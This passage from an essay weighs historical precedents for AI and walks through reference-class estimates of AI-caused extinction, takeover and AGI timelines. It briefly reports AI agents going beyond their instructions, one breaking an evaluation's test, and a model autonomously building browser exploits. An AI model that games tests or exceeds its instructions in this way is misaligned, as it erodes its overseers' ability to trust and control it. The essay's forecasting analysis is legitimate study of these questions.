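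People still chose the problems, built the systems and decided what counted as an answer. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI's researchers picked the target, but the model worked out every step without human help. They couldn't get the same result with Chrome. A program that can choose its own means in this way is already much more than an ordinary instrument, but it isn't a creature that pursues its own aims.

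AI developers have disclosed some less clear cases, in which their agents went beyond their instructions while carrying out a task. Stewart reports a harmless example in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's tests, which uses a board game. Older machines also did things their operators never intended, sometimes fatally, as when a boiler exploded because a part failed. These agents, however, were working competently towards a result by a route nobody had approved. This is a mild form of what one would expect from Carlsmith's argument about power as a means, and it has no good parallel in the history of electricity.

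The significance of the incidents is difficult to judge because companies choose which cases to publish, and can publish only those they notice. Outsiders cannot compare the number of incidents with the enormous number of tasks that agents complete as asked. People discovered these cases and could respond to them, so the cases show imperfect control rather than a loss of control.

AI still falls short on whole jobs. Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether leading models could automate AI research and development, and Stewart's short answer is "not yet". In its own measurements, described in the previous section, Anthropic found no part of its research that Claude did with full autonomy.

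Simple arithmetic shows how the same AI systems can prove famous theorems and fail at a job. Suppose an AI succeeds at a certain kind of task half the time. If a program can check the answer, four independent attempts give the AI a 94% chance of at least one success. But if a job consists of ten such tasks in a row and nobody can check any of them until the end, the chance of getting all ten right is about 1 in 1,000. Raising the success rate on each task to 95% would raise that chance to about 60%. Real attempts aren't independent, and people don't get everything right the first time either, but the example explains why AI succeeded first in mathematics and code. It also suggests that AI could become able to do whole jobs rather quickly once it does single tasks reliably enough.

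### What separates the positions

Most of the economic evidence fits every position, because all of them allow for an investment boom, small early effects on productivity and a young industry that grows very fast. Furman's 0.3% therefore doesn't prove that AI is ordinary, nor does the fivefold growth in revenue prove that it isn't.

Four observations distinguish these views more clearly. Most firms use AI only lightly even though prices are collapsing, which favours the ordinary-technology view. So does the continued need for people to choose goals and coordinate the parts of a job, although believers in a second rise of Homo sapiens mostly expected this need to last beyond 2026. The mathematical proofs favour those who expected AI to match or pass the best human minds in some fields within a few years. The agents that exceeded their instructions are weaker evidence for the same view, because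 nobody knows how common such behaviour is.

Some of the remaining uncertainty should be resolved by the end of 2028. If AI revenue is still growing fivefold a year then, the comparison with electricity will be very hard to defend. If growth has fallen to 30% or 40% a year and most firms still use AI lightly, Hanson's candidate for a new growth mode will look like another sector that grew fast and then slowed.

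| Position | What it predicted for these years | What people had observed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as the next growth mode | A small sector growing at about the new rate, with little effect on total output | Developers' revenue growing about fivefold a year and new computing capacity 2.5-fold, at unsteady rates; no sector doubling every two weeks |
| The most important century | AI starting to automate science, long before anyone could lock in a set of values | AI solving major problems in mathematics but not yet automating AI research; no evidence about lock-in |
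| AI as a second rise of Homo sapiens | AI rivalling the best human minds and beginning to act outside human direction | Rivalry in mathematics; some agents exceeding instructions, while people still choose the problems and supervise the work |
| AI as an ordinary technology | Heavy investment, quick uptake by individuals, slow change in firms and continued human control | All four so far, but with prices falling much faster than in earlier cases and discoveries arriving years sooner than expected |
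| No precedent fits | Nothing definite, except that each comparison should fail somewhere | Each comparison does fail somewhere, as it would for almost any new technology |

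## Turning the precedents into probabilities

A forecaster who can't decide which precedent fits AI can use several. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Luke Muehlhauser suggests combining several outside views, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjusting the result for anything they leave out. For example, a visitor choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's advice and a general liking for Asian food, and then change plans after eating a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour.

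Zach Freitas-Groff and Tom Davidson have both done something like this for AI. Freitas-Groff estimated how likely AI is to end in disaster, and Davidson estimated how soon it will match humans.

### Base rates for extinction and takeover

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) estimates the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. For each reference class he collected several estimates and averaged them, giving less weight to those he thought redundant or uninformative. He then averaged the classes, giving the most weight to the arrival of more capable species and the second most to known threats such as asteroids. These are his results for extinction within fifty years.

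| Reference class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Species that died out after one arrived | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Inventions that might have seemed able to end humanity | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Faulty products | Recalls and serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents and deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
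| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, biological attacks and similar dangers | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The estimates in the species class range from 0 to 67%. The highest is the share of megafauna genera, or groups of related large animals, that died out shortly after humans arrived. Counted by species, the share is 50%. But other apes and primates are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knew of none that had driven another species extinct. So he also divided the 50% by eight, the number of great ape species, to get 6.25%, and by 450, for all primates, to get 0.11%. He also included mammals that people had introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eaters didn't raise it.

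The same extinctions can therefore support an estimate of 50% or 0.11%, depending on whether AI is grouped with humans or with primates in general. People usually use this precedent because they expect AI to have whatever sets humans apart from lemurs. The 50% is relevant only if they are right, and in that case the division that gives 0.11% makes no sense. The number of extinctions can't show whether AI will have that trait.

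He also had to decide how fast AI would act, since humans took thousands of years to do this damage. One method was to estimate how many computations human brains had performed by then, and how soon computers could perform as many. By that measure, fifty years would be enough time for AI to do everything humans did. He also gave weight to the possibility that AI would move no faster than a biological species, in which case fifty years would be too short to matter.

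The choice of average matters as much as any of this. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, so the largest ones dominate. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so one very small estimate can lower it greatly. Freitas-Groff used the geometric mean of the odds. For estimates of 50% and 0.11%, that method gives about 3%, while the arithmetic mean is about 25%. The arithmetic mean is thirteen times the geometric one in the species class as a whole, and more than a hundred times across all the classes.

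The geometric mean is reasonable when several people estimate the same quantity and each may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. But if the estimates come from rival hypotheses, one of which is true, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. A forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to resemble humans or an average primate should say 25%, because there is an even chance that the true figure is 50%. Most of the disagreement here is about what kind of thing AI is, so the arithmetic mean seems the better choice.

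The geometric mean is also very sensitive to low estimates. A single zero would make it zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest estimate. His list of known threats includes the collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly chance of at most 10^-660. With equal weights on the 16 entries and no adjustment, this estimate alone would have lowered the mean by about 40 orders of magnitude.

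### Other human species

A reader of the exercise suggested that Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* would be a better comparison than mammoths, because people and AI would compete for many of the same resources. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and found that the genus *Homo* had included about 18 species, and that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one of them, the Neanderthals. The study he thought best attributed most of the other extinctions to climate change. One in 18 is 5.6%, which is close to his average for species in general, but he left this reference class out because the real rate was so unclear.

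Alexander's version of the same comparison gave a chance of about 100%. He and Freitas-Groff disagree about causes and what counts as extinction. Freitas-Groff didn't count species that disappeared by interbreeding with a larger population, and many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA.

His denominator is also too large, because it includes species that died out before Homo sapiens appeared and so were never at risk from it. If only six of the 18 were still alive by then, the rate is 17% if Homo sapiens caused one of the extinctions and 100% if it caused all six. Better fossil evidence could narrow this range, but it wouldn't show whether AI would compete with people as two kinds of human competed with each other.

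### The record of inventions

To get a usable number from a record without a single human extinction, Freitas-Groff used a statistical rule that behaves as if someone had already seen half a success and half a failure. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the rule gives the next one a chance of

1 / (2n + 2).

Freitas-Groff's estimate depends on how finely he divides the history of technology. Some of his counts treat each threatening invention separately, which gives about 80 cases and a probability of 0.6%. Grouping the inventions into distinct categories gives about nine cases and a probability of 5%. Using Laplace's rule as the prior, which starts from one success and one failure, would raise that 5% to 9%. He suggests treating these figures as upper bounds because they leave out the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

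Humanity's survival of all nine categories is also weaker evidence about the tenth than people might expect. Even if each of the nine had a 40% chance of ending humanity, there would be a small chance, about 1%, of surviving them all.

Some precedents did lead to transformation. Freitas-Groff looked for changes on the scale of writing or the industrial revolution and found an average chance of 13.7%. The estimate was 17.8% for inventions that might have looked transformative beforehand and 1.25% for historic inventions in general.

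### What his totals can bear

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. He concludes that AI is much more likely to gain a large role in the world than to kill everyone. Such control needn't be hostile, since AI might manage the resources on people's behalf.

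He calls the work rough, and it contains some arithmetic errors. His average for AI's future share of the economy is 30.5%, which is below the lowest estimate in that class, 34.3%. His geometric mean for deaths from AI systems so far is higher than the largest figure used to calculate it. Neither error affects the species or inventions classes, but both are reasons to rely on the broad ranges rather than the second digit of any figure.

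### How long people have tried and failed

Forecasters can also look only at how long researchers have been trying to build AI, and ignore what it might do. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has used, and whether it has produced AGI. Davidson asks what this person should have believed in 2021 about the chance of AGI.

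The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, with each year as one attempt. After 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing in each of the following 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

since everything between the first and last terms cancels. So the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this was much too high. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, which is unreasonably high for an ambitious research project. The results also depend on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. Counting each month as an attempt raises the chance of success within the first decade to 99%, and counting every two years lowers it to 83%.

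He therefore replaced the initial 50% with 1/N, where N depends on how hard the problem seemed at the start. After n years without success, the chance for the next year becomes 1/(N + n). He chose N by looking at several reference classes.

- Technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build often arrived eventually. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, he estimated a 25% chance within a century, which makes N about 300.
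- Technologies that transform work and society are rare, so the yearly chance of any particular one should be below 1 in 130.
- Mathematicians settled about 1 in 170 of the notable open conjectures each year. He considered this class the least relevant, though it had the best data.

With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 4%. The 64 years of failure barely affect this, since they lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who thinks AGI by 2036 is almost impossible must therefore have expected, even before anyone had worked on the problem, that it would take many centuries, because decades of failure are not enough to justify that view.

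Counting years treats 1960 and 2020 as equal amounts of effort, however. When Davidson counted growth in the total work of AI researchers instead, the estimate rose to 8%, and when he counted growth in the computing power behind the largest systems, it rose to 15%. He gave the three methods a weight of 30% each and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. A simple average with those weights is

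0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.1%.

His full calculation, which also adjusts the weights for past failures, still gives about 8%. Other inputs he found plausible give results from 1% to 18%. Karnofsky treated the central estimates, including 13% by 2060, as a starting point for his own higher estimates.

### What has happened to such estimates since

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI systems were or how quickly they were improving. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. The omission now makes them too low. If the person in isolation learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2026, the version that counts years would give a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, down from 4.2%, because fewer years remain. Over the same period, people who could see what AI was doing became much more confident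 that AGI would arrive soon.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed a panel of AI experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 20% by 2039, which is as high as Davidson's central estimate for 2100. The panel's definition is somewhat easier to meet, since it allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, but that can't explain much of the sixty-year difference.

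Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI even sooner. In February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their median forecast had once been 50 years away.

The estimates have moved in both directions. FutureSearch (2026) found that most of the forecasters it followed moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and that several then moved them later. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) conceded that the project's original method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what length of task AI would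 have to manage before it could replace those programmers.

Davidson's later work also relied more on causes. In 2023 he published a new version of Ajeya Cotra's compute-based forecast that added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. His 2021 estimate is still a good answer to the claim that past failure makes AGI very unlikely, but it is out of date as a forecast.

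Experts on the 2026 panel also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it would match farming, and an 11% chance that it would match the rise of humans. That leaves about 30% for something smaller. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer.

### A worked mixture

The following example uses three of the precedents to calculate the chance of explosive growth within 30 years. All the inputs are invented. Each weight is the probability that AI will behave like that precedent, and the next column gives the chance of explosive growth if it does.

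| Reference class | Weight | Chance of explosive growth | Contribution | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 25% | 0.25% |
| New growth mode | 30% | 40% | 12% | 45% | 18% |
| New species | 20% | 70% | 14% | 30% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | | 26.5% | 100% | 39.25% |

The first set of weights gives 26.5%. The last two columns halve the weight on ordinary technology and increase the other two in proportion, which raises the answer to about 39%. Doubling the 1% chance for ordinary technology instead would add only half a percentage point to the original 26.5%. Weights of 90%, 8% and 2% would give 5.5%, and weights of 10%, 50% and 40% would give 48%, so two people who agree on every chance in the third column could still get answers that differ almost ninefold.

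It doesn't take much evidence to halve that first weight. Suppose someone starts with the first set of weights and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if AI is a growth mode or a new species as if it is an ordinary technology. Bayes' rule changes the odds from 50:50 to 25:75, which match the new weights. Some people might treat the mathematical proofs of 2026 as evidence of this strength. Others would answer that an ordinary technology could well have produced them, so the proofs are about equally likely either way and the weights should barely change.

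History can't settle that argument, because the answer depends on what would cause AI to follow one precedent rather than another. To weight the precedents, a forecaster has to judge whether machines will take over the last human tasks in research, whether factories and laboratories can keep up with software, and whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The resulting probabilities therefore come mostly from inside-view judgments about what AI will be able to do, even though mixing precedents looks like taking an outside view.

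Such judgments can beat a long record when people understand the causes well. Muehlhauser's example in *Model Combination and Adjustment* is the speed at which a computer chip carries out successive operations. This speed had risen for decades through several kinds of hardware, so an outside view favoured further increases. Engineers who understood heat and power consumption had reason to expect trouble around 2005, and the trend broke in 2004. But people can know about a cause and still misjudge the size of its effect. A researcher who reviewed the industry's planning reports found warnings about the obstacle alongside speed targets that turned out to be far too high.

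The calculation also assumes that AI will fit exactly one class. AI might spread through law firms like electricity while transforming AI laboratories much faster, in which case the three rows wouldn't be mutually exclusive. A forecaster might also reserve some weight for the possibility that no precedent fits. If that possibility gets 20% and the other weights shrink to make room, the total is 21% plus 20% of an unknown chance, which is between 21% and 41%.

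### Using the numbers

Calculations like this are most useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. With the chances in the table, anyone who puts explosive growth below 2% must be about 98% sure that AI is an ordinary technology. Someone who is only 80% sure must either accept a higher figure or explain why even a new growth mode or a new species would probably not bring explosive growth. Freitas-Groff similarly says of his own exercise that even if people can't agree on a reference class, they can see which ones they need to reach a high or a low number. In his case, the high numbers depend heavily on what humans did to other animals.

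The totals are not frequencies, and one outcome thirty years from now would provide little evidence about which set of weights was right. Explosive growth is only about 1.5 times as probable under the 39% forecast as under the 26.5% one, and its absence is only about 1.2 times as probable under the lower forecast as under the higher one.

Short-term forecasts can at least show whose judgment has been good. The 2026 panel also predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers from experts, superforecasters and the public were between 3 and 3.5 hours, roughly double the level when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported that one of Anthropic's models had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.
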